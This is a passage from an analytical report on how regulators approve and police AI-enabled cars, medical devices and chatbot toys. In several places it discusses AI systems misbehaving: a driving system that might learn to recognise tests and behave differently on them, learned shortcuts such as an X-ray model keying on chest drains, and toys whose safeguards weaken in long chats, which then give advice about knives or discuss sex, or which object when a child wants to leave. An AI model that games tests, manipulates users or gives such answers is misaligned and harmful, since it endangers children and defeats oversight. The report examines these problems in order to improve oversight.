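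UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which first took effect in January 2021, contains the rules on hacking. A manufacturer needs two approvals. The authority first audits the company's cybersecurity management system, meaning its procedures for finding and reducing risks from design until the cars are off the road, and issues a certificate if these are adequate. It then checks whether the company applied the procedures properly to the particular type of vehicle. The Italian Ministry of Infrastructure and Sustainable Mobility's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022) sets out a separate workflow for each approval. After sale, the manufacturer must keep monitoring for attacks and report the results to the authority at least once a year.

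The EU made Regulation 155 compulsory for new types of vehicle in July 2022 and for all new vehicles two years later. Porsche stopped selling the petrol version of its Macan in the EU in 2024 because the car's older electronics didn't comply. A product regulator kept the car off the market for poor cybersecurity without needing proof that anyone had hacked it.

The regulation also fits well with the industry's own standard, ISO/SAE 21434. The UN task force that worked on the regulation overlapped with the team writing the standard, according to Lexgo's *Why all companies should care about the UN's cybersecurity software update regulations*. The United Kingdom's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, tells manufacturers in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the two sets of requirements match closely.

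UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to have a process for judging whether a software update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer must consult the authority again before releasing the update. An identification number shows which approved software the car is running. The process must also protect updates against tampering and keep the car safe if one fails halfway through.

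This handles changing software better than the CE mark does, but it depends on the manufacturer noticing that an update matters. That can be difficult with a neural network, because retraining it to recognise road cones better may also change how it reacts to cyclists.

### The EU's rules for driverless vehicles

The EU's 2022 regulation covers faults, misjudgements and attacks in a single approval. It requires "functional safety" when something malfunctions and "operational safety" when the system misjudges a situation, such as by failing to detect an object in fog. It relies on Regulation 155 for protection against unauthorised access and on Regulation 156 for software updates.

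The manufacturer must submit an analysis covering component failures, cases where the vehicle misinterprets its surroundings, foreseeable misuse, deliberate tampering and cyber threats. It must also show that its safety and cybersecurity departments communicate effectively. This is sensible, because otherwise one department could consider a map of stop signs safe while another knew that outsiders could edit it.

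The approval authority's assessors must be competent in both ISO 26262 and the SOTIF standard. For cybersecurity, they need only be able to "make the necessary link" with Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434. An assessor could therefore approve the shuttle's response to a worn sign but rely on a colleague's cybersecurity certificate for its response to a sign that an attacker has altered with stickers.

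The vehicle must be no riskier than a comparable one with a human driver, both overall and in each type of situation that matters for safety. The authority spot-checks the manufacturer's argument and conducts or witnesses tests, which can't all be simulations. It also audits the company's safety management system and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. It can withdraw the certificate if it finds serious problems that the company doesn't fix immediately. The manufacturer remains responsible for the vehicle's safety after approval.

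These rules have applied only to vehicles that operate in a predefined area, drive a fixed route or park themselves in a car park. Manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added tests for automated parking so that the EU could lift the cap for that use first. Cars that park themselves may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people or objects in their path.

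### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum voted for identical rules on automated driving under two international agreements, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported. The version under the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation 185, binds the countries that apply it. The United States, China and Canada belong to the other agreement, from 1998, under which the rules serve as a template for national law.

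Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) predicted that the rules would take effect within about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months from 30 July to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of those countries object.

The draft UN regulation on automated driving systems covers cars that need no driver and cars that let the driver look away but may prompt them to take over. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must show this in a "safety case", which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured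 argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The authority audits the company's safety management and reviews the case. After sale, the manufacturer must monitor the cars and report significant safety events.

The rules depend more on these audits, arguments and reports than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group said this in March, according to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. This approach makes sense for driving, because a company could train its software to pass any fixed set of tests, but it also gives manufacturers a lot of freedom. Proposed guidance on the "competent and careful" driver, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lets companies choose how to compare their system with such a driver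 and doesn't presume that any one method is better. Much therefore depends on whether the authority has staff who can recognise a comparison that makes a system look better than it is.

In October, the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no instructions for assessing them, and that some assessment instructions don't correspond to any requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

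### Rules for machine learning

Under ISO 26262, engineers must write down what the software has to do and trace each requirement to the part that does it. A neural network that recognises stop signs has no line of code describing a stop sign. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts the functional safety and SOTIF standards to such systems. It treats the training data as part of the design, so engineers have to specify what the data should contain and check it for gaps, such as a lack of images of worn signs. They also set safety requirements for the network, gather evidence that it meets them and keep monitoring it after release. ISO/SAE 21434 still covers attacks on the network.

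It is even harder to trace requirements when one network does everything from interpreting the camera image to deciding how to steer. Japan told the UN drafting group in October 2026 that such "end-to-end" systems can respond flexibly to traffic but make it difficult to see why the car did something, reproduce the behavior or find the cause of an accident. It proposed examining whether these systems need their own requirements.

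The Netherlands suggested an "AI management system" alongside the existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and updates. The authority would audit how a company collects data, trains and tests its models, and controls changes to them. One stated advantage is that manufacturers wouldn't need a new approval for each model update. That would save a great deal of work, but an authority might never examine the model actually driving the car.

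### Whether SOTIF covers misalignment

SOTIF seems a natural place to address misalignment, because it covers harm that occurs without a fault or an attacker. Its standard, ISO 21448, also covers gaps in the specification, where engineers forgot to say what the system should do. The heating controller that let the pipes freeze had such a gap, and the cold night was the triggering condition.

Suppose the shuttle's developer trains it on recordings of human drivers and rewards it for keeping to the timetable. Many of those drivers rolled through stop signs when the junction looked empty, and the shuttle learns to do the same, even though it recognises every sign. A SOTIF analysis could find the problem by testing the shuttle at quiet junctions, and EU law requires it to obey traffic rules in any case.

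The European Commission's regulation may even classify this as a malfunction. It defines "malfunctioning behaviour" to include "unintended behaviour" compared with the design intent, which is close to a definition of misalignment. An authority could therefore refuse to approve the shuttle without deciding whether its learned habit was a fault or a misjudgement, but it would need a test that reveals the habit.

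SOTIF testing assumes that a car will behave the same way on a test track as on a street with the same conditions. Emissions tests relied on a similar assumption, and in 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars had software that could recognise the tests and reduce pollution during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, so this wasn't a case of misalignment, but it got through type approval for years. If a driving system learned by itself to recognise tests, investigators would find no incriminating code or emails. Monitoring cars after sale would help if the manufacturer looked for cars rolling through stop signs and didn't wait for crashes.

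SOTIF also requires engineers to be able to describe a system's function and surroundings. They can list most of what happens on a shuttle's route, and the harm they need to prevent is a crash. They couldn't make a similar list for a general-purpose AI agent that writes software, sends emails and runs other programs, and much of the harm it could do wouldn't involve physical injury.

A misaligned vehicle may also be hard to stop. The EU regulation gives passengers a way to request a stop, but the driving system itself carries out the request, as with the heating controller's off switch. An absolute right to switch the system off could also be unsafe, because the person in the driver's seat might be asleep. In October, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that cars under Regulation 185 must respond to a request to hand over control, but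 complete the handover only if the person is ready to drive.

### Self-certification in the United States

The US government doesn't approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test the vehicles afterwards, investigate defects and order recalls. Many of the standards assume a human driver. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) describes a project that examined how 81 of the standards apply to new designs, including automated vehicles.

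In May 2026 the United States still had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving, according to Inside Global Tech. The June vote doesn't change that by itself. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start the process of adopting some or all of the rules, or give written notice of why it can't. In July, NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance, which may cover safety cases, and it will accept comments until July 2027. Companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving, and in March NHTSA (2026) sought to extend a streamlined version of that requirement for three years.

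NHTSA's power over defects is broad enough to cover hacking. In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely took control of a Jeep Cherokee through its entertainment system's mobile connection and disabled the accelerator while a journalist was driving it on a motorway. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles and sent owners USB sticks with corrected software, while the mobile carrier blocked the route the researchers had used. The company maintained that it had found no defect, but NHTSA oversaw the campaign as a safety recall and investigated whether the repair worked. A cyber response team at the Department of Homeland Security could only publish an alert about the flaw.

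NHTSA has also dealt with unsafe software that was neither faulty nor hacked. In 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because their driving software could let them roll slowly through some stop signs. Tesla had designed it to do that, so this wasn't misalignment either. If the software had learned the habit instead, US law would probably still treat it as a defect. The weakness of the American system is that NHTSA usually learns of such a habit from cars already on the road, while a European authority has a chance to find it before anyone buys the car.

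The Commerce Department does block some vehicles before sale, out of concern that foreign governments could use their communication or automated driving systems to collect data or take control of the cars remotely. Its connected-vehicle rule of January 2025 bans passenger cars whose communication or automated driving software comes from companies with sufficient links to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. A similar ban on communication hardware starts with model year 2030. The bans apply regardless of how safely the cars drive. Manufacturers must declare that they comply, but they don't have to show that the software drives safely or resists hackers.

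## AI medical devices and the US Food and Drug Administration

In December 2022, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which already regulated the safety of medical devices, explicit powers over their cybersecurity. Makers of most connected medical devices must show the FDA that a device resists hackers before they sell it, a requirement US carmakers don't face for cars. The FDA now judges both whether an AI tool reads X-rays accurately and whether an intruder could tamper with it.

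Most devices that need FDA review go through the 510(k) process, in which the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. New types of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo process. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

### What section 524B requires

The new powers are in section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code. The section applies to any "cyber device", meaning a device that contains software the manufacturer installed or authorised, can connect to the internet, and has features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. In its guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA counts a device with a USB port as able to connect to the internet, even if the manufacturer never meant anyone to put it online.

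A company that applies to sell a cyber device must do three main things:

- It must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including how it will handle reports from outside researchers.
- It must have development and maintenance processes that give "reasonable assurance" of security. It must also supply updates, on a regular schedule for known weaknesses and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks.
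- It must provide a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components, including commercial and open-source ones. If researchers find a flaw in a common component, the list shows which devices contain it.

These duties apply to applications filed since 29 March 2023. They cover an older device only when its manufacturer files a new application, for instance to change the device.

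The FDA gave companies a few months to adjust and generally didn't turn away applications solely for missing cybersecurity information until October 2023. Blue Goat Cyber, a security firm, advises clients that missing information can now put an application on hold at the first technical screening. The FDA can also reject a complete application if the product's security is poor. In one FDA example, the software for a nursing station's alarms lacks the encryption to protect against a newly discovered threat. If the company can't supply adequate data, the FDA would probably find that the product is not substantially equivalent to the older product it is compared with, which would keep it off the market.

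The FDA's power continues after a device is sold, because a company that doesn't maintain its security processes or supply the required updates commits a prohibited act under the statute.

### Threat models and exploitability

The statute is about a page long, and most of the detail comes from the guidance. The FDA reissued it in February 2026, partly to match a new rule on manufacturers' quality systems, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Companies may use methods other than those in the guidance if those methods still satisfy the law.

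The FDA recommends that companies start with a threat model, an analysis of what an attacker could reach and how the company will prevent or limit the damage. It advises them to assume that an attacker controls the hospital's network and can alter, delete or repeat messages, and to consider attacks that harm many patients at once. For example, if every bedside monitor on a ward restarted together, there might not be enough nurses to watch all the patients.

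The company should then test the device's defences by feeding it malformed data, looking for default or easily guessed passwords, and commissioning penetration tests, in which testers try to break in. The report should state how independent those testers were from the developers. This matters because the FDA mostly reviews the company's documents and doesn't repeat the tests.

Security analysis differs most from ordinary safety analysis in how it treats probability. Under ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, engineers consider the likelihood and severity of a harm, and past failures can help them estimate the likelihood. The FDA argues that this doesn't work for attacks, because past incidents can't predict what an attacker will do next. CENELEC makes the same assumption in its draft standard for machinery.

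The FDA wants companies to assess exploitability, meaning how easily an attacker could use a weakness. Suppose software for reading chest X-rays crashes when it receives a file with a rare kind of damage, which happens once in 50,000 scans. A hospital that takes 200 X-rays a day would see a crash about every 250 days, and staff would restart the program. A safety engineer might reasonably leave the bug alone. But an attacker who knew about it could keep the software from working by repeatedly sending it damaged files.

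The FDA recommends separate safety and security assessments, with a method for passing risks from one to the other. If a bug could disable a device's software for a night, the security team would tell the safety team, which would work out how the outage could harm patients. The manufacturer should also expect weaknesses to become easier to exploit as a device ages. If a hired tester can break in today, more people will probably be able to do so in ten years, when hospitals may still be using the device.

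### The Contec patient monitor

The Contec CMS8000 is a Chinese-made bedside monitor that displays a patient's heart rate, blood pressure and other vital signs. Hospitals had used it for years before section 524B took effect. On 30 January 2025, CISA and the FDA both published warnings about it.

An outside researcher had reported a problem to CISA, which then examined the software in Contec's patient monitor. CISA set up a test network with an invented patient. When the monitor started, it connected to an internet address written into its code and began sending the patient's data there unencrypted. The address belonged to a university, not to Contec or a hospital. The monitor could also copy files from that address and overwrite its own software without checking what it was installing. An intruder could use this function, which CISA called a backdoor, to make the monitor show false readings.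 Contec sent CISA new versions of the software, but they didn't remove the problem.

Claroty, a security company, disputed the word "backdoor". Its researchers found that Contec's manuals suggested the same address for the hospital's own central monitoring station, and concluded that bad design was a more likely cause than a deliberate backdoor. That seems plausible, but a hospital would have had to respond in much the same way, because the data could leave the building either way.

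The FDA told hospitals to stop using the monitor if they relied on its remote monitoring. It told other hospitals to unplug the network cable, turn off any wireless connection and use the monitor only at the bedside. It also said it had authorised the monitor only for wired connections, although some units on sale had wireless. The agency knew of no injuries, deaths or cyberattacks linked to the problem, and no software fix was available at the time.

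These warnings were advice. The two agencies' powers to give orders were quite different:

| Order | Who could give it |
|---|---|
| Stop distributing the monitor, or recall it | The FDA, if it found a reasonable probability of serious harm or death |
| Keep new monitors out of the country | The FDA, working with customs |
| Disconnect monitors in hospitals run by civilian federal agencies, such as Veterans Affairs | CISA, through a binding directive |
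| Disconnect monitors in a private hospital | The hospital itself |

CISA had the evidence about the software but no power over Contec, and the FDA, which did have that power, might have struggled to justify a compulsory recall without any known injuries.

Section 524B would have given the FDA a better chance of catching the monitor's connection to the university before sale. A company must now submit evidence of secure development, and the FDA recommends a diagram of all the device's external connections. But a company could leave the university's address off the diagram, carelessly or on purpose, and a list of software components wouldn't reveal it either. An independent tester who watched the monitor's network traffic probably would have noticed the connection.

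### The agreement between the FDA and CISA

The agencies handled the Contec case largely as they had planned in a 2018 agreement. The FDA signed it with the Department of Homeland Security a month before Congress turned the department's cybersecurity division into CISA. The agreement made the department the central coordinator for medical device vulnerabilities. The department receives reports, works with researchers and manufacturers, and consults the FDA on medical questions, including how a vulnerability could harm patients. The two also hold regular and emergency calls.

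The agreement doesn't give either agency any of the other's legal powers. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended updating the agreement because it no longer matched how the agencies were organised, and both agencies accepted the recommendation.

The law that created section 524B requires the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, to consult CISA's director when it reviews the premarket cybersecurity guidance. The FDA must also publish up-to-date information on how hospitals and manufacturers can get help from CISA. CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, and the FDA expects manufacturers to design new devices free of every relevant one.

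This arrangement works best when a report clearly concerns a vulnerability. A radiologist who finds that an AI tool keeps missing the same disease would have no obvious reason to contact CISA.

### How the FDA reviews AI

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its 4 September 2026 update, according to IntuitionLabs, a software company. The list isn't complete, because the FDA finds devices by searching for AI-related terms in its public summaries. A July 2026 study covered in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* found that authorisations were concentrated in specialties that rely on images. The FDA regulates only some of the AI in health care, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. Hospital billing software, for example, isn't a medical device, and many consumer wellness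 products aren't reviewed either.

A manufacturer can use the 510(k) process for an AI device even if the older product it is compared with has no AI. The two products must have the same intended use, and the AI device must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the FDA says a company should explain how it collected its training data, how it built the model and how well the device works for different groups of patients. The test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. Tests at three or more US sites in different regions may be appropriate. If the software advises a doctor, the company may also need to compare doctors' performance with and without it.

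The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices still wasn't final in October 2026. The FDA had put it on the lower-priority "B-list" in an earlier agenda, but now lists it among its top priorities for the fiscal year that ends in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even the final version won't be binding, but the FDA based the draft partly on its experience of reviewing AI devices, so its reviewers may already be asking similar questions.

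AI models also change more often than most devices, and a company that wanted to retrain a model might need a new FDA application each time. The 2022 law that added section 524B therefore also established the predetermined change control plan, which lets a company get approval for changes in advance. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If a later change follows the plan, the company can release it without submitting a new application.

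The FDA first finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, dates from August 2025. In *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk point out that some changes still need a new application. For example, a company with a plan to make its device better at detecting collapsed lungs couldn't use that plan to add cancer detection.

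The FDA goes further than the UN's rules on software updates for cars, because it approves the method for changing a model and may never see the resulting model. This saves the FDA and manufacturers a lot of work, but it makes the tests in the plan very important.

The FDA is still deciding how to review generative AI, such as software that drafts a radiology report. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess these devices' risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. By November it had received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The FDA plans to draft guidance during the current fiscal year.

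### A chest X-ray tool that looks for the wrong thing

Suppose the chest X-ray software looks for collapsed lungs and moves suspected cases to the top of the radiologist's queue. The company tests it on X-rays from three hospitals that supplied none of the training data. The test includes 200 patients with a collapsed lung, and the software flags 176 (88%). It also raises few false alarms.

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, a thin tube that shows up on an X-ray. In this test, 160 of the 200 patients already had a drain.

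| Patients with a collapsed lung | Number | Flagged by the software |
|---|---|---|
| Already treated with a drain | 160 | 156 (97.5%) |
| Not yet treated | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| All | 200 | 176 (88%) |

In 2020, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues found a small case of misalignment in a research model trained on a large public collection of X-rays. The model had partly learned to detect collapsed lungs by recognising the chest drains used to treat them. It therefore performed worse on untreated patients, who most need a doctor quickly.

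The FDA's draft addresses this kind of problem more directly than Article 15 of the EU's AI Act does. The FDA warns that a model can learn from "confounders", features that happen to accompany a disease in the training data. One example is a ruler that appears in photos of skin cancer. If only one hospital put rulers in its photos, testing at other hospitals would reveal the problem, but it wouldn't help with the drains, because hospitals everywhere use them. The FDA acknowledges that such errors are especially hard to find when the same confounder is in both the training and the test data.

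The safety review is most likely to find the problem through subgroup analysis, in which the company reports results separately for different kinds of patient. The FDA suggests groups based on sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, hospital and equipment, along with any other relevant confounding factors. Drains could count as a confounding factor, but somebody at the company or the FDA would have to think of them, and the company would need to know which patients had one. In the draft, the FDA asks for groups large enough to give statistically reliable results only if the company makes a specific claim about them. Forty untreated patients are enough to show the gap here, but if there had been only four, missing two would have proved very little.

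The cybersecurity review would examine the same software, because the software receives images over the hospital's network. The company would analyse whether an intruder could alter an X-ray on its way to the software, steal patients' data or poison the training images. In its AI draft, the FDA lists bias among the problems that an attacker could introduce or exploit, and it wants at least penetration tests and tests with malformed data. These tests are not designed to find a flaw that the model learned from genuine data.

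A security tester could still find the model's reliance on chest drains by luck. Someone trying to fool the software might draw a thin tube on an X-ray of a healthy lung and see the software move the patient to the top of the queue. The company would then have to treat that reliance as a vulnerability. But a tester who concentrated on passwords and network connections would never try altering an X-ray.

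Once the device is in use, a radiologist still reads every X-ray, so the usual harm from an error would be delay. If an untreated patient gets worse during a four-hour wait, staff may blame a busy night rather than the device. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, but only if someone connects them with the device. The FDA encourages companies to monitor how well their AI performs in use but generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for a 510(k) device.

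A change control plan could make the problem worse. Suppose the plan lets the company release a retrained model if it still detects at least 88% of collapsed lungs in the same test. The new model detects collapsed lungs in all 160 treated patients but in only 16 of the 40 untreated ones. Its total is still 176 out of 200, so it passes, although it now misses 60% of the patients who most need it.

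The cybersecurity guidance wouldn't add much scrutiny either. Even when a changed algorithm needs a new application, the FDA generally considers the change unlikely to affect security if the software's structure and connections stay the same. That makes sense for a corrected formula but is harder to justify for a retrained model, because new training data gives an attacker another chance to poison the model.

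The company could avoid this problem by setting a separate minimum for patients without drains, and the FDA could require one before approving the plan, but either would first have to suspect that drains were the cause.

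## AI toys and other consumer products

AI toys can be sold without the kind of approval that the FDA gives an AI tool for reading X-rays. Many send a child's voice over the internet to a commercial chatbot and play back the reply. In tests since 2025, some told researchers where to find knives or talked to them about sex. The toys weren't broken, nobody had hacked them, and the testers reported no injuries. Regulators who are used to dealing with hazards like burns and choking now have to decide whether a conversation can make a product unsafe.

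### What the tests found

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer advocacy group, reports on dangerous toys every year. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys for the group's 40th report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. One couldn't stay connected to the internet. The researchers asked the other three about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour.

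| Toy | Marketed for ages | Dangerous objects | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket | 3–12 | Mostly refused, but said where to look for plastic bags | Kept to clear limits |
| Miko 3, a small robot | 5–10 | Mostly refused, but said where to find matches and plastic bags | Forgot what the tester had said after a few prompts at most |
| FoloToy's Kumma, a teddy bear | Not stated | Said where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Discussed sex in explicit detail |

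Kumma usually tried to change the subject in short exchanges. In long ones, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, it brought up sexual topics that the researchers hadn't mentioned. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows. Miko 3's poor memory made it less engaging but also made its safeguards less likely to weaken.

The researchers also told the toys they wanted to leave. Miko 3 sometimes objected, and once shook its head with a scared expression. When a tester wanted to go and play with friends, it would play a music video, and Murray and colleagues couldn't tell whether its maker had intended this.

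These tests give little idea of how often a child would hear such things, because the toys' answers varied between attempts and few five-year-olds would ask the same questions. For its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media for families, tested Miko 3 and two other toys using accounts set to ages 6 to 13. Its researchers rated 27% of the outputs inappropriate for children. In the group's survey, only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys had reported inappropriate remarks, and the group concluded that the true rate was much higher. The test can't establish that, because the researchers deliberately raised sensitive topics. But the 4% isn't reliable either, because a third of those parents didn't know whether the toy had said anything inappropriate.

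PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). One of them, Kumma, now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Two others, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and became less reliable as conversations continued. The panda also listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. Alilo had promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after its bunny failed the year before. A robotic pet from Ropet took photos of a researcher even when the setting meant to prevent this was on.

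### Who took the toys off sale

According to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, OpenAI acted first, suspending FoloToy's access a day after the 2025 report, and FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its Kumma bear. The bear was back on sale within about a month.

A model's developer can cut off a toy company faster than any regulator, but only if it knows what the company is doing. In March 2026, PIRG found more than 20 toys running on ChatGPT. Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* describes how PIRG's researchers also built simulated teddy bear chatbots on three major platforms in under 15 minutes each, with little vetting. Google's terms banned using its Gemini models in products for under-18s, but some toys used them anyway.

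Retailers went further in late 2026. In November, *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reported that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had pulled the toys PIRG had flagged. More than 155 child-safety groups and experts then asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling all chatbot toys for under-16s. By 2 December, Amazon had removed most chatbot toys aimed at children, according to *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026). The removals included products from Miko and Curio, whose toys had done better than Kumma in 2025.

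Amazon now requires brands to get its approval before selling AI toys, but the campaign group Fairplay told Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, that it was unclear how this would work. eBay had not done the same. No US regulator requires a check on what a toy says before it goes on sale. Amazon's check is private, and the company can change the criteria at any time.

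Two states have also passed bans. California will ban the manufacture and sale of certain companion chatbot toys for under-16s for four years from 1 January 2027. New York's five-year ban covers toys intended for children aged 12 and younger and starts on 22 February. Because these laws ban the whole category, regulators do not have to test the toys' conversations, but toys that might pass such a test are banned too.

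### The Consumer Product Safety Commission's legal test

The CPSC, the main US regulator for toys, protects the public from "unreasonable risk of injury". The Consumer Product Safety Act defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness. Courts decide whether a risk is unreasonable by weighing its likelihood and severity against the cost of reducing it. In 1978 a federal appeals court overturned part of a standard for swimming-pool slides, partly because the risk of paralysis was only about one in 10 million.

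Suppose a company has sold 50,000 talking bears, and their advice about matches leads to five burns a year. If each burn costs $40,000 in treatment and suffering, the yearly harm is $200,000, and a better filter costing $60,000 a year would be worth requiring. If the advice led to only one burn every two years, the yearly harm would be $20,000, and the filter would not be worth requiring. The commission would struggle to find out how many burns the advice caused, because hospital records are unlikely to mention it.

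A company must report to the CPSC immediately, even if no one has been hurt, when it learns that its product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. In 2026, a treadmill company agreed to pay $16.875 million for failing to report a fall hazard immediately, the CPSC announced. A company that learned from the news that its toy bear had given advice on lighting matches might also have to report it, though no court has settled whether bad advice is a defect.

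The commission's power over software is also uncertain. The act defines a consumer product as an "article", which clearly includes a toy bear and the software that makes it work. In 2014, Nest recalled about 440,000 smoke alarms because a feature that let people silence them with a wave of the hand could delay a real alarm. The company fixed them with a software update that disabled the feature. A chatbot app is harder to call an article. The commission might therefore have power over a bear that tells a child how to light a match but not over a phone app that gives the same answer using the same model.

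Harm that isn't physical mostly falls outside the authority of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). When the CPSC held a hearing on connected products in 2018, it said it would consider whether a change to a product's code could make the product physically dangerous, but would not consider privacy or data security. A sexually explicit conversation with a child would fall within its authority only if the commission could show that the conversation risked serious illness.

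US law requires a laboratory recognised by the CPSC to test children's toys before sale. The tests follow the mandatory toy standard, which covers hazards such as small parts, magnets, batteries and noise but has no test for what a toy says. The commission also enforces a limit of 100 parts per million for lead, and it found 65 shipments of toys above the limit in the first half of 2025, according to Murray and colleagues. A laboratory can measure lead in a sample and learn something about the whole batch, but a chatbot may give a harmless answer in the laboratory and a dangerous one at home, and the toy company can switch to a different model after the test.

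The commission has also had internal problems. President Trump fired three commissioners in May 2025, and a federal appeals court upheld the firings in September 2026, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members* (2026). Two new members restored the quorum on 8 September, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). Former staff fear that more than a year of cuts has left the agency weaker than ever, according to Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken*. CPSC disagrees and reports that in October its inspector general credited its leadership with fixing some old management problems. Better management could speed up recalls, but the commission's small staff still has to cover AI toys and thousands of other products.

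### The EU's rules for consumer goods, radio equipment and toys

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation has applied since December 2024. It covers consumer products that have no specific safety law and fills gaps for those that do. It defines a safe product as one that presents no risk, or only minimal risks that are acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection.

Article 6 lists what companies and authorities must consider when judging a product's safety. Where relevant, this includes cybersecurity features that protect the product from outside interference, and its "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities". A manufacturer's safety assessment must therefore cover a toy's learned behaviour. The recitals also mention the risks that connected products pose to mental health, especially children's. An authority that finds a product dangerous can order an online marketplace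 to remove the listing, and the marketplace must do so within two working days.

The regulation is less clear about whether it covers stand-alone software. It defines a product as an "item" and doesn't mention software, whereas the EU's 2024 directive on product liability expressly includes it.

Toys with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth must also meet cybersecurity rules under the Radio Equipment Directive. Since August 2025, internet-connected radio equipment has had to avoid harming networks and protect users' personal data and privacy. The privacy rule also covers toys that aren't online. EN 18031, the harmonised standard for these rules, covers access controls, secure updates and secure storage. Toys that meet the standard are presumed to comply with the rules, but the Commission limited this presumption for toys that don't let parents control access. The Cyber Resilience Act is due to replace these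 rules in December 2027.

In 2017 Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, now the country's main AI authority, banned a talking doll called My Friend Cayla because anyone nearby could connect to it by Bluetooth and listen to or talk to the child. The agency classed the doll as an illegal hidden transmitter and told parents to destroy it. It could do this without evidence that anyone had used the doll to eavesdrop.

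The new Toy Safety Regulation extends the general safety requirement to children's mental health, which manufacturers of digital toys will have to consider in their safety assessments, but it doesn't apply until 1 August 2030. Until then, toys fall under a 2009 directive written before chatbots could hold open-ended conversations, so an authority that wants to act on a toy's conversations would probably rely on the General Product Safety Regulation.

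The AI Act may help in extreme cases. Since February 2025, it has banned AI that exploits children's age to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even if nobody intended this effect. A toy that kept urging a child to do dangerous stunts could violate the ban, but one that gave a single bad answer probably wouldn't.

### A British product regulator with a cybersecurity job

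The United Kingdom's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) is a product-safety regulator within the business department. Since April 2024 it has also enforced the security rules for consumer connected products under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022. Manufacturers can't use a universal default password such as "admin", and they must publish a way to report security problems and state how long they will supply security updates.

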